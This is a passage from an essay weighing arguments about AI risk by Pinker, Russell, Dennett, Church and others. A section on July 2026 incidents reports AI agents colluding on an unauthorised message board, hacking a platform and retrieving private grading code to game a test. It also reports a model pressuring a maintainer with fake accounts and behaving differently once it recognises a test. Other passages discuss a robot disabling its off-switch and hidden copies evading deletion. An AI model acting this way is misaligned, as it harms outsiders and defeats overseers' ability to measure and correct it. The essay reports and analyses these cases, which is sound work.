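In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to the news site Decrypt. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Google attributed the unusually high score of its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment. That month it published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) and a post on the model's safeguards, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), which Anca Dragan wrote with Raluca Ada Popa.

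This need not contradict METR. By the formula above, if AI had doubled the speed of DeepMind's researchers, overall progress would have risen by only about 20 per cent, which a company could easily miss from one model to the next. The two companies may also differ in how much research they have handed to AI.

Six weeks later, DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited Gemini's recovery to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, according to DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026). The firm SemiAnalysis had written in August that DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory, so Kavukcuoglu had reason to make the comeback sound exciting. The October figures deserve more weight than the interview, but they are older, and a few weeks can matter at the pace of progress METR reports.

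### From a pause to a speed limit

Tegmark and Tallinn also took the subject to the public. In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that called on all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if they would not. Tegmark, Tallinn and Russell all signed it, but no leading company paused.

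Tallinn had explained why to the Future of Life Institute two years before, saying that people join races because others have joined, and then cannot get out. He had also said that humanity's remaining time is better measured in computer clock cycles than in years. This points to a weakness in the letter, because factories would keep making chips during a pause in training, and laboratories would resume with more computing power than before. In October 2025 the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with no set end date, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support.

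Tallinn gave away much of his fortune to groups working on AI risk, but he also invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. In 2019 he told Palladium that the safety staff at DeepMind and OpenAI were very competent, whereas he had heard that the culture at Google Brain discouraged talk of safety. Backing the developers who worry most is a reasonable strategy for someone who expects others to build the technology anyway. It also means that he helped fund the company where METR found that the runaway process may be beginning. In his essay, he suspects people with a financial interest in AI of playing down the danger, but he has such an interest himself and still warns about it.

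By 2026 people inside the industry were also asking for restraint. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. According to Brinsa, he argued that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is allowed to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain.

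If each generation took half as long as the last (12 months, then 6, 3, 1.5 and so on), all of them would fit into two years. The minimum wait of two months between generations prevents this and limits each developer to six generations a year. Progress could still be very fast, and a wait does nothing to align the models. It would also work only if every serious developer observed it, so somebody would have to check. In 2019, Tallinn suggested preparing to regulate computing power the way governments regulate nuclear materials. Inspectors cannot easily tell what a processor is running, but large numbers of processors are hard to hide, and satellites can observe the energy they draw.

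## Steven Pinker: intelligence does not bring a will to power

Steven Pinker accepts the physics in Tegmark's essay. He holds that knowledge, reasoning and purpose are kinds of information processing, so he agrees that machines can be intelligent. But in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he denies that an intelligent machine would want to rule people, or that people would let it. Much of his essay is about whether machines or institutions do more to shape a society, and he applies his answer to government surveillance before he turns to AI.

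### Institutions before machines

Pinker starts from Wiener's idea that a society corrects itself through feedback. He takes this to mean that ideas are ordinary physical causes. A law, for example, is a pattern of information stored in many brains that changes what those people do. He concludes that a society with good institutions can turn new technology to human purposes. Pinker shares Wiener's trust in open societies but little of his dread of runaway machines, which he thinks is hard to reconcile with that trust.

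Pinker's best evidence is that death rates from accidents at work, at home and in transport have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their twentieth-century peaks. Governments and engineers achieved this by counting accidents and then changing designs and rules. Pinker finds it absurd to suppose that the same society will suddenly give an untested machine control of the physical world.

The record is impressive, but the method depends on learning from accidents. Car makers could study thousands of crashes because each one killed only a few people. No one would be left to study an accident that killed everyone, so Pinker's comparison holds only if smaller AI accidents come first and people act on them.

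### The surveillance example

In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum told a class of graduate students, including Pinker, not to work on speech recognition because its only conceivable use was government surveillance. He was wrong about its uses, which now include dictating to a phone, and Pinker thinks he was also wrong about what makes a state repressive. Governments burned heretics when people wrote with quills, and Britain jailed the philosopher Bertrand Russell for pacifism when radio was new. Today's democracies have far better technology, yet they let comedians insult the president every night. The most technologically advanced countries also tend to be the freest. Pinker concludes that almost all the variation in freedom of thought comes from norms and institutions rather than technology.

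The comparison between countries doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Rich democracies have both good institutions and good technology, so their freedom may hide any harm the technology would do under a worse government. A fairer test would compare places under the same regime. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman came close in *AI-tocracy* (2023), a study of China. They found that local unrest led authorities to buy more facial-recognition AI, which reduced later unrest. In *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch described an app that police in Xinjiang used to pool data about residents and pick out people for investigation.

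Institutions still explain why China's government uses such systems in this way and Denmark's does not. The harm a government does is probably its will to repress multiplied by its means. A government with no wish to repress does little harm with a million cameras, while one with a strong wish does more harm the better its tools are. Pinker has shown that the will varies a great deal, but not that the means do not matter. He writes that democratic governments lack "the will and the means" to watch every bar and bedroom, and AI makes the means cheaper. If a million people each talk on the phone for an hour a day, a state needs 125,000 listeners on eight-hour shifts to hear it all. Software can now transcribe and sort the calls, so the state no longer has to rely on the loyalty of human listeners.

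Events in the United States fit Pinker's argument better. His essay warned that vague laws and prosecutors free to choose their targets threatened liberty more than telescreens did. Marriott (2025) reported in *Steven Pinker*, an interview for *The Times*, that by October 2025 the Trump administration was trying to bar Harvard from federal research money, and that one of Pinker's students had taken a job at a think tank because he feared his opinions left him no future in universities. Neither kind of pressure depended on surveillance technology. But Pinker also told Marriott that social media had let a billion people punish others for breaking norms, with little downside for themselves. If so, a technology has changed how norms work, which is hard to reconcile with "almost none".

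### Being smart and wanting something

Pinker's central argument about AI is that intelligence and goals are separate. Intelligence finds ways to reach a goal, but the goal has to come from somewhere else. Humans are both intelligent and inclined to dominate because they evolved through natural selection, which is competitive. Pinker thinks people who fear a power-hungry machine are mistaking a drive that comes from a circuit in the human brain for part of intelligence itself.

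Pinker defended this view against Stuart Russell in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell* (2020), a recorded conversation and the fullest exchange between any two of the book's contributors. He answered the argument that self-preservation is an instrumental goal by saying that his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it in a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings, because it evolved to serve the colony.

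The phone and the bee do not quite answer the argument. A phone makes no plans, so it has no use for intermediate steps. The bee gives up its life when that serves the colony, but until then it stays alive because a dead bee cannot defend the colony. Pinker is right that no law makes a machine preserve itself at all costs, but Russell's coffee robot would not do that either. Russell told Pinker that he knew of no serious thinker on existential risk who believed in a will to dominance.

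The premise that intelligence is separate from goals also supports the case for worrying about AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls it the orthogonality thesis and uses it to argue that a brilliant machine could still pursue something worthless or terrible. Pinker shares the premise but considers the name a "fancy-schmancy" label for David Hume's point that reason cannot choose our ultimate ends. The same premise implies that intelligence does not bring kindness, so the outcome depends on which goals people manage to put into the machine.

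Pinker does offer one argument that reason can lead to morality. He told Russell in 2020 that anyone who has to persuade others cannot get far by insisting that only their own interests count, because "me" and "you" are logically interchangeable. That pushes reasoning beings towards something like the Golden Rule. But as he says, the argument works on those whose interests depend on how others treat them. A machine would depend on people less as it became more powerful, so the argument is weakest for the most powerful machines, which matter most here.

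### One quantity or a box of gadgets

Pinker also describes intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", each with the knowledge to solve some kinds of problem, rather than a single substance that animals have a little of, people have more of, and future machines will have in unlimited amounts. He argues that adding gadgets does not make a machine omniscient, because it still has to learn about a messy world by acting in it and waiting for results.

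He developed this in two exchanges with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In the first, published on Aaronson's blog as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), Pinker argued that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. A basketball tactic, for example, is smart if you want to win and stupid if you want to throw the game. Aaronson admitted that he could not define superintelligence but thought that a simulation of Albert Einstein's brain running a thousand times faster would be an example. Einstein took ten years to get from special to general relativity, and at that speed he would need less than four days.

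Pinker replied that in many areas "Einstein was no Einstein". In the early 1950s Einstein thought only a world government could save humanity, and a faster Einstein would just have given the same advice sooner. Pinker also doubted that speed would help much in science, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If it takes n yes-or-no choices to specify a theory, there are 2ⁿ candidates. Since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000, a blind search that runs a thousand times faster can handle only ten more choices.

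That is true of a blind search, but Aaronson answered that he had assumed a machine with Einstein's own talent for finding shortcuts, and only then speeded it up. Pinker's other point survives better. Particle accelerators and clinical trials run at their own pace, however fast the scientists think. If f is the share of research time that goes on waiting for experiments, then a thousandfold increase in thinking speed gives

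overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f)/1,000)

| Share of the work spent waiting | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 1% | 91 |
| None | 1,000 |

Pinker is right that speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science by as much. But a tenfold speed-up in medicine would fit a century of progress into a decade. Mathematics belongs in the last row because it needs no experiments.

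A month later, in Aaronson (2022), *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker explained why he defends the use of IQ but would not extend the scale beyond the cleverest human. IQ rests on the finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Pinker replied that good swimmers also tend to be good fencers, but nobody learns how bodies work from a pentathlon score or builds a super-athlete by extrapolating one. He compared "superintelligence" to "superpower", saying that anyone would recognise Superman but no one will ever meet him.

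Aaronson pointed out that this had changed the question, because Pinker now seemed to accept that people would recognise superintelligence if they saw it, and to deny only that it could exist. Evolution gives some reason to doubt that denial, since it limited the size of the brain, as Tallinn also observes, and nothing in our ancestors' lives selected for algebraic number theory. Aaronson added that we think of phones and aircraft as mere tools because people still do so many things better, and he asked what would happen when machines did everything important better.

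Pinker's theory of intelligence may be correct without making anyone safer. He told Aaronson that horsepower is a meaningful number but does not explain how a car moves. Horsepower still helps predict which car will win a race. Russell's reply to Kevin Kelly also applies here, since a machine with enough good gadgets could still outplan its operators.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever the right definition of intelligence, and that later models will be more intelligent again. He adds that the models best at translation also write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts, often without special training in either. That looks more like a general ability than Pinker's account would suggest. Alexander accepts that the improvement must level off somewhere, but sees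 no good argument for putting the limit just below human ability. No one has proved that the limit lies far above human ability, but the burden of proof has shifted towards Pinker's side since 2019.

### Idiot savants, and a brain in a vat

Two of Pinker's arguments depended more on when he was writing. He described the programs of 2018 as idiot savants that needed gigantic sets of examples and a precise measure of success, and that could not reason abstractly. This was fair to most of them. It was a reason not to expect a takeover in 2019, but it did little to rule out a later one, and machines have since become far more general.

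Pinker was slow to adjust to the progress of language models. In June 2022 he admitted to Aaronson that large neural networks had refuted his intuitions, but he doubted that bigger ones would stop making silly mistakes. He also said that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write articles, except to show off how well it could fake them. ChatGPT was released five months later. Alexander collects similar doubts from 2019 and 2023. One mistake discussed in 2022 was failing to work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. GPT-4 could do that sum, and in 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. As late as October 2025, Pinker told Marriott that inventing facts was built into the design of language models, which made him sceptical of the wilder predictions for office work.

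Pinker also argues that even a machine that wanted to take over would be "an impotent brain in a vat" without human help, because people would have to supply its processors, electricity and robots. He says the way to avoid a malevolent computer that controls everything and that nobody can switch off is simply not to build one.

This argument is a useful corrective to stories in which a program conquers the world as soon as someone turns it on. But people have commercial reasons to connect a capable machine to the world, since an isolated one earns nothing. By 2026 companies were giving AI agents computers, passwords and internet access. A machine with internet access doesn't need robots if it can pay or trick people into doing physical work for it. "Don't build one" is sound advice, but it works only if every builder follows it. Pinker says institutions exist for this purpose, but he points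 to none that could enforce the advice.

### Would a clever machine know what we meant?

Pinker most enjoys attacking scenarios in which a machine misreads its instructions. In one, a machine told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town, and in another, a machine asked for paper clips makes them out of everything, including people. He calls these stories self-refuting because they require designers clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without a test, and a machine that can rewire brains but makes "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". In his view, intelligence is the ability to balance conflicting goals and work out what a speaker intends, so an engineer could not build an intelligent machine and forget to include these abilities.

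In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), published on Why Evolution Is True, Pinker accused Russell of imagining an outlandish machine with no safeguards and then announcing that machines need safeguards. He wrote that nobody builds anything to serve one goal regardless of the consequences, and that even his Cuisinart has a safety guard.

When they talked in 2020, Russell's first answer was that the number of goals makes no difference. However many goals a machine has, they combine into a ranking of possible futures, and the machine picks the top one. For example, the controller of Pinker's dam might score each plan by the electricity it produces minus the wear on the turbines. One plan scores 100 − 20 = 80. Another holds the water higher, floods a village and scores 110 − 20 = 90. The controller has two goals and still floods the village, because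 neither goal covers it. The designers can add the village's safety as a goal, but then they have to think of everything else people care about. Russell's example was the colour of the sky, which appears on no list of human values, though people would be furious if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

Pinker relies on testing to catch such omissions. Russell replied that Intel ran billions of test calculations on its Pentium chip and still shipped it with a fault in its arithmetic. (The fault was in division, not multiplication as he says.) If an error turns up once in nine billion random cases, a billion random tests have only about a one in ten chance of finding it. Testing a powerful machine is harder, because engineers would have to simulate everything it might do to the world as well as what happens inside it.

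Russell also had a real example of a foolish objective. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, had told him that only someone extremely stupid would deploy a powerful system worldwide with the wrong objective. Russell asked about maximizing clicks. LeCun said Facebook had stopped doing that years ago, and when Russell asked why, he said it was the wrong objective. The exchange undermines Pinker's claim that sensible engineers do not make this mistake. It also supports Pinker a little, since Facebook noticed the problem and changed course, which is the sort of feedback he has in mind.

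The argument that a machine would be too clever to misunderstand us has a deeper fault. To show that machines will not harm us, Pinker treats concern for all our goals as part of intelligence, even though his argument that they will not crave power depends on goals being no part of it. Russell complained that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean that a machine always behaves as we would wish. By that definition there is no danger, and the difficulty is how to build such a machine.

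Russell's essay in *Possible Minds* makes the same point against Rodney Brooks, who had argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would inevitably understand the trouble it was causing. Russell answers that you cannot tell from a chessboard and its pieces that the aim is checkmate, because the same set can be used for suicide chess, where players try to lose their pieces. Similarly, a machine could know every fact about the world without those facts giving it a reason to care about what people care about.

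The chessboard example is a good reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence makes a machine benevolent. It is a weaker reply to what Brooks said, because it leaves out the players. A machine that watched thousands of games and read a few books on chess would soon work out what most players were trying to do. Similarly, a chatbot asked to keep a dam's water level steady will usually know that drowning the town is unacceptable. So Pinker and Brooks were largely right that understanding comes with capability. But understanding what people want does not guarantee that a machine will act on it, which follows from Pinker's own distinction between beliefs and desires.

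In his last answer in 2020, Pinker argued that the complexity that stops people from foreseeing every failure would also stop a machine from becoming superintelligent. This argument rules out an omniscient machine, but not one that outperforms people, since a chess program can beat a person without foreseeing the whole game.

By the end of the conversation, Pinker and Russell disagreed less than their slogans suggest. Pinker conceded that he had perhaps overestimated the common sense of AI researchers. Russell said he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because there would probably be early warnings, after which people would either solve the problem or restrict further development.

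### The incidents of July 2026

Pinker wrote in 2019 that no program had "made a move toward taking over the lab". In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, which investigated, reported in August that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that many of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been finding out how OpenAI was scoring the test. According to OpenAI, a few agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

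The same month, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. In October, it reported that when it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test, the model attacked just as often. Yet when researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that the attack would be harmful.

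Pinker's sentence about the lab is therefore at least slightly out of date. The agents did not try to enslave anyone, but they did interfere with the computers of the people examining them. His claim about motives holds up fairly well. Nothing in either report suggests that the agents wanted to dominate anyone; they broke into computers to learn how they were being marked. They look like Russell's machines, which take whatever helps with the task and don't need a wish for power to do so.

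The British finding is stronger evidence against the self-refuting scenario. Pinker assumed that a machine would harm people only if it misunderstood them, and he thought a clever machine would not misunderstand them. This model could describe the harm and went ahead anyway. The result doesn't prove that it weighed the harm at the time and dismissed it, since a model, like a person, can answer a question about ethics but never consider that question during a task. But it does show that a system can have knowledge of what people would object to without using it to decide what to do.

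The two incidents also count against the image of a brain in a vat, because people had supplied the computers and connections before anything went wrong, simply to run a test. But the agents still depended entirely on machines that people owned and could switch off, and neither incident shows whether an AI could take control of factories or power stations.

Pinker can fairly say that both incidents happened during tests, where he would want failures to happen. The British test ran with the internet connected and the model's safeguards against hacking turned off, so it is a poor guide to how the public version behaves. But Pinker had harmless tests in mind, not ones that harm outsiders. The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less and more often said that they were being tested. Unlike a Cuisinart, a model that recognises a test may behave differently because of it. Suppose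 a model attacks in 20 per cent of the cases it takes to be real and never attacks when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, researchers will measure a rate of 2 per cent and may think the model is safer than it is.

*AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026) is an October interview with Kaplan, who had worked on AI for decades. He discussed the incidents involving rogue agents and still thought the pessimists were mistaken.

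### Pinker against Alexander

Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate on 20 September 2026. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), arguing that formal debates reward wit and dominance more than truth. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous but granted that AI has real dangers. He had listed some for Aaronson in 2022: mass unemployment, systems that sort people unfairly, and systems that criminals use to deceive people. He expected each to need its own mixture of policies and patches, as falls, fires and drownings do.

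Alexander's reply in October covered the history of Pinker's doubts, and Pinker responded in November with a very long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). It opens with the ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander helped write. In that ending, an AI waits until people believe they have solved alignment, cures most diseases, ends poverty, and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because humans are in its way.

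Two of Pinker's arguments from 2019 do not reach this story. The machine has not misread a wish, and it doesn't kill from a love of power. A better weapon against it is a complaint that he made in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), that such arguments pile one dubious assumption on another. Suppose the story needs five things: machines far more capable than people, goals that conflict with ours, successful concealment, control of enough factories and weapons, and failure by everyone to stop it. If each has an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of

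0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3 per cent

Alexander puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. For this route alone to produce those odds, each step would need a probability of roughly 72 to 80 per cent. That is high, but some steps make others more likely. A machine that far surpasses people is more likely to deceive them, and one that has deceived them is more likely to be running their factories. There may also be other routes to extinction. Multiplying the probabilities is therefore useful for finding which step two people disagree about, but it is a bad way to decide who is right. Pinker dismisses such odds as "moods with decimal points", a phrase that Robbins (2026) quotes with approval in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*.

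Pinker has another objection to worrying about extinction, which he put to Russell in 2020. If even a minute chance of a big enough loss justified any expense, he argued, we should all be guarding against toxic killer gerbils. Meanwhile, he said, clever people neglect climate change, pandemics and nuclear war. Russell replied that if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding killer gerbils, it would be reasonable to ask whether this was wise. Pinker's objection is a good one against people who multiply a tiny probability by trillions of future lives, but it doesn't work against Alexander, who thinks the probability is large.

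The two are closer on policy. Robbins, whose piece is a satire, notes that both consider AI dangerous, want governments to regulate it and oppose a ban. Pinker also makes fun of the date in the title of *AI 2027*, which was then about six weeks away. The joke is a little unfair, since the killing in the story takes place in 2030 and *AI 2027* gave 2027 only as the most likely year for the decisive advances, with later median dates. But in his September letter he usefully suggested that bets should be about predictions someone can check. A bet on extinction fails this test because nobody would be alive to settle it. A better bet would be on how often AI agents attack outsiders when they believe nobody is testing them, if anyone can find a way to measure this.

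## Daniel Dennett: build tools, not artificial persons

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher at Tufts University, worried that people would treat AI as a person. *Wired* ran a version of his essay "What Can We Do?" on the day the book was published, under the title *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (Dennett, 2019). In it, he argues that strong AI, a machine with a mind of its own, is possible in principle but not desirable. The AI that people can already build is not necessarily evil, but it becomes dangerous when they mistake it for strong AI. "We're making tools, not colleagues," he writes, and he wants laws that keep the difference clear.

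Dennett developed this position partly by arguing with his friend Joseph Weizenbaum, who had warned Pinker's class against speech recognition. In the full text in Brockman's draft, Dennett complains that Weizenbaum could never decide whether AI was impossible or possible but evil. Dennett saw no good argument that it was impossible, since people are themselves "robots made of robots made of robots", down to their proteins. But he agreed with Weizenbaum that nobody should try to build it.

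### How options become obligations

People accept a small drawback in exchange for a new power, and soon they cannot do well without it. Dennett's phrase for this is "options become obligatory". For example, most mammals make their own vitamin C, but primates ate so much fruit that they lost the ability. Credit cards are convenient, but they also let governments and companies cheaply record where people go and what they buy. Cash, the anonymous alternative, may disappear.

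AI could create dependence in two ways, which vitamin C and cash illustrate. Primates lost the ability to make vitamin C. People who prefer cash still know how to use it, but they can't once shops stop accepting it. Similarly, programmers may forget how to write code, or they may remember and still lose their jobs to colleagues who work faster with AI.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, randomly assigning them to stop for either fourteen days or one. Most of them used AI mainly to get work done. Those who stopped for two weeks became a little less lonely than the others (a coefficient of −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Some wrote that they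 had asked people for help with things they would normally have given to AI.

These users could still live without AI, at least for two weeks. But the experiment supports Dennett's point about small losses. Asking a chatbot saves the trouble of asking a colleague, but asking colleagues for help is one of the ways people keep in touch. Two weeks is too short to test what happens when a whole profession reorganises itself around AI, which is the kind of dependence that would be hard to reverse.

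### What Turing did not foresee

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for a person in a typed conversation. He adapted the test from a game in which a man tries to convince a hidden judge that he is a woman. To win, the man would need a good theory of what women are likely to say, so Turing could reasonably suppose that a winner was intelligent. In Brockman's draft, Dennett finds a hidden premise in this reasoning, which is that only a conscious, intelligent agent could come up with a winning strategy.

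Deep learning offers another way to win Turing's imitation game. Thousands of people have described burning a hand on a stove, and a program that finds patterns in their descriptions can produce a convincing one without having a hand. Dennett thought Turing had not foreseen this because Turing had not imagined fast computers that could search the internet.

He still defended the test, provided the judge was ingenious enough. Human possibilities are what he calls "Vast", far too numerous for any record to contain. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of strings twenty words long is

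10,000²⁰ = 10⁸⁰

which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but if only one in 10⁴⁰ made sense, there would still be far more than people have ever written. The judge should therefore invent something new instead of looking for gaps in what the machine has read.

Language models have since become good at answering questions that nobody has asked before. The philosophers Anna Strasser and Eric Schwitzgebel trained one on Dennett's writings, put ten philosophical questions to it and to him, and asked experts on his work to pick out his answers. The experts did better than chance but were often wrong. Dennett held that a machine that passed a test by a really ingenious judge would have to be a conscious agent of some kind. As models improve, it becomes harder to defend both this test and his claim that they are only tools. He seems to have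 recognized this problem. Schmidt (2024), in *Dr. Daniel Dennett*, summarises a talk from the March before he died, in which he urged his audience not to insist that systems like ChatGPT would never reach "real understanding".

### The intentional stance and false advertising

The intentional stance is Dennett's name for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. For example, a person can predict that a chess computer will take an undefended queen by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. Nobody could predict the move by tracing the current through the computer's circuits. The assumption works whether or not the computer has a mind. People treat one another this way all day, and Dennett calls the urge to do so "almost overpoweringly strong".

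Weizenbaum discovered this by accident in the 1960s, when he wrote ELIZA and was dismayed to find people having heart-to-heart talks with such a simple chatbot. Programmers can respond this way too. Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* describes how the Google engineer Blake Lemoine declared in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was conscious and had feelings. Google dismissed him for breaching confidentiality, so the dismissal did not settle whether he was right about LaMDA.

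AI companies encourage the mistake by giving their products names, voices and charm. Dennett calls this false advertising and wants people to condemn it. His reason is that people were beginning to make life-or-death decisions on the advice of systems whose workings nobody could inspect, and a friendly manner encourages them to trust such systems more than they should.

The rule is harder to apply than he suggests. Ordinary conversation is the most useful way to control a language model, so some of its human manner is part of the product. A chatbot's claim to have enjoyed its lunch is plainly deceptive, but it is less clear whether its claim to understand a question is. Users also cannot just give up the intentional stance, because it is often the best way to predict what a model will do. They would have to use it without letting it affect how much they trust the machine. Dennett admits that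 the skill of treating an apparent person as a thing is "an ugly talent", and that even trained operators would sometimes befriend their tools.

### Why a robot cannot sign a contract

Dennett once challenged students in a seminar to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf, not as a stand-in for an owner. The robot would have to understand the clauses and, which is harder, be something that others could rightly hold responsible, unlike a small child. He thinks robots fail this test because, like Superman, they are too invulnerable to make a credible promise. Prison would hardly inconvenience a robot, and dismantling it would not kill it if someone had saved its software. People with weekly backups would be in the same position, since they could dive off a high bridge on Saturday and be restored on Sunday from Friday night's backup.

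The argument can be put as a sum. Self-interest makes someone keep a promise when

chance of being caught × loss if caught > gain from cheating

Suppose cheating gains 100, the chance of being caught is 80 per cent, and prison or destruction counts as a loss of 500. A robot with hidden copies loses nothing unless the authorities find every copy, and they have a 90 per cent chance of finding each one.

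| Who promises | Expected loss from cheating | Does self-interest keep the promise? |
|---|---|---|
| A person who would go to prison | 0.8 × 500 = 400 | Yes |
| A robot with a safe backup | 0.8 × 0 = 0 | No |
| A robot with 10 hidden copies | 0.8 × 0.35 × 500 = 140 | Yes, narrowly |
| A robot with 20 hidden copies | 0.8 × 0.12 × 500 ≈ 50 | No |
| A company with 500 in the bank | 0.8 × 500 = 400 | Yes |

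Deleting a machine's copies can therefore make its promise credible, but only if somebody can find nearly all of them and the machine minds being deleted. The second condition is a serious problem. Russell's coffee robot disabled its off-switch because it had something to lose by being turned off. If engineers made a machine fear deletion so that courts could punish it, they would give it the same reason to resist its owners.

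Companies are a better objection to Dennett. They can't be imprisoned either, but people sign contracts with them because creditors can seize their money. A machine could likewise put down a deposit that it would lose if it broke its word. It would have to value the money, but money makes most goals easier to reach. So Dennett has not shown that a machine could never be a party to a contract. He could reply that he asked for a morally responsible agent, and that a company is one only through the people who run it. Companies also vary in how much they have to lose, and one with no money and an owner who can easily replace it is about as untrustworthy as Dennett's robot.

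People also keep promises when nobody could catch them breaking one, and a machine might be honest by character too. Copying would make this easier to check, since engineers can test a thousand copies of a model, which they can't do with a job applicant. But the developer can retrain the model after it makes a promise, and then a machine with a somewhat different character has to keep it.

### Licences, bonds and an inverted Turing test

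Dennett wants people to be liable for the AI systems they make, promote and operate. He would hold anyone who encourages people to trust a system more than it deserves morally and legally accountable. He would license the operators of powerful systems, as governments license pharmacists and crane operators, and require them to be bonded, so that a guarantor pays if they cause harm. Insurers would then refuse to cover a system until its makers had searched hard for its faults. Makers would also have to publish the questions that their system cannot responsibly answer, in lists far longer than the side effects read out in drug advertisements. They would pay heavy penalties for any flaws they "overlook".

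To get a licence, an operator would take an inverted Turing test, which tests the judge instead of the machine. Candidates would pass only if they could find the gaps in a system and the places where it oversteps its competence. The idea is clever because it trains people to resist the intentional stance when it misleads them.

The scheme suits a hospital's diagnostic system better than a chatbot, which anyone with a phone can operate. A licence would also go out of date quickly, since a new model has different faults from the one the operator trained on. Penalties for hidden flaws seem more durable, because they fall on a small number of companies that can pay them. By 2026 outside evaluators such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute were doing part of what Dennett had in mind, though they examined the machines and not the people who use them.

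### George Church and the rights of machines

George Church starts from the situation Dennett wants to prevent. He assumes in "The Rights of Machines" that many new kinds of mind will exist, and asks how they should treat one another. In the extract that Long Now published, he recommends less concern about "us versus them" and more about "the rights of all sentients".

Church does not expect prohibitions to last. He argues that a red line moves as soon as the benefits of crossing it seem to exceed the risks, even briefly. Before Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by IVF, was born in 1978, many people feared she would be a monster, but few would fear that about an IVF baby now. New minds may also come from biology. Church describes lab-grown brain tissue that might one day grow larger than a human brain. Dennett's advice would therefore have to restrain software companies and also medical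 researchers, some of whom are looking for treatments for dementia.

Church then asks who gets rights. Corporations can already own property, so he thinks other machines will probably acquire similar rights. He also discusses a 2015 lawsuit on behalf of two chimpanzees, which failed because the court said chimpanzees have no duties and responsibilities in society. Dennett reasons similarly about contracts. Church answers that the same reasoning could apply to children and disabled people, and he is right that it goes too far. It is wrong to hurt a child even though a child cannot sign a contract. The contract argument shows at most that a machine should not have the rights that go with responsibility. Whether people can wrong a machine depends on whether it has feelings, and Dennett recommends building machines that have none.

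Church is less convincing about how to recognise a mind. In Brockman's draft, he asks what practical difference it makes whether someone who convincingly claims to be conscious or in pain has the same inner experience as we do. Nobody checks this in a sociopath or a baby. But a language model learns its words from people who were in pain, so it can make a convincing claim whether or not it feels anything. Church also predicted that people would find it hard to erase a machine that had befriended them and pleaded for its life. Dennett expected much the same behaviour and attributed it to a trick.

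### The debate with David Chalmers

Brockman's Brooklyn debate between Dennett and Chalmers was titled "Is Superintelligence Impossible?", but both men thought it was possible in principle. In his introduction to Dennett's essay, Brockman lists Chalmers among the philosophers who say that consciousness cannot be computed, which is misleading. Chalmers is best known for the "hard problem", the question of why brain activity should come with any experience at all, but he has also suggested that machines might be conscious.

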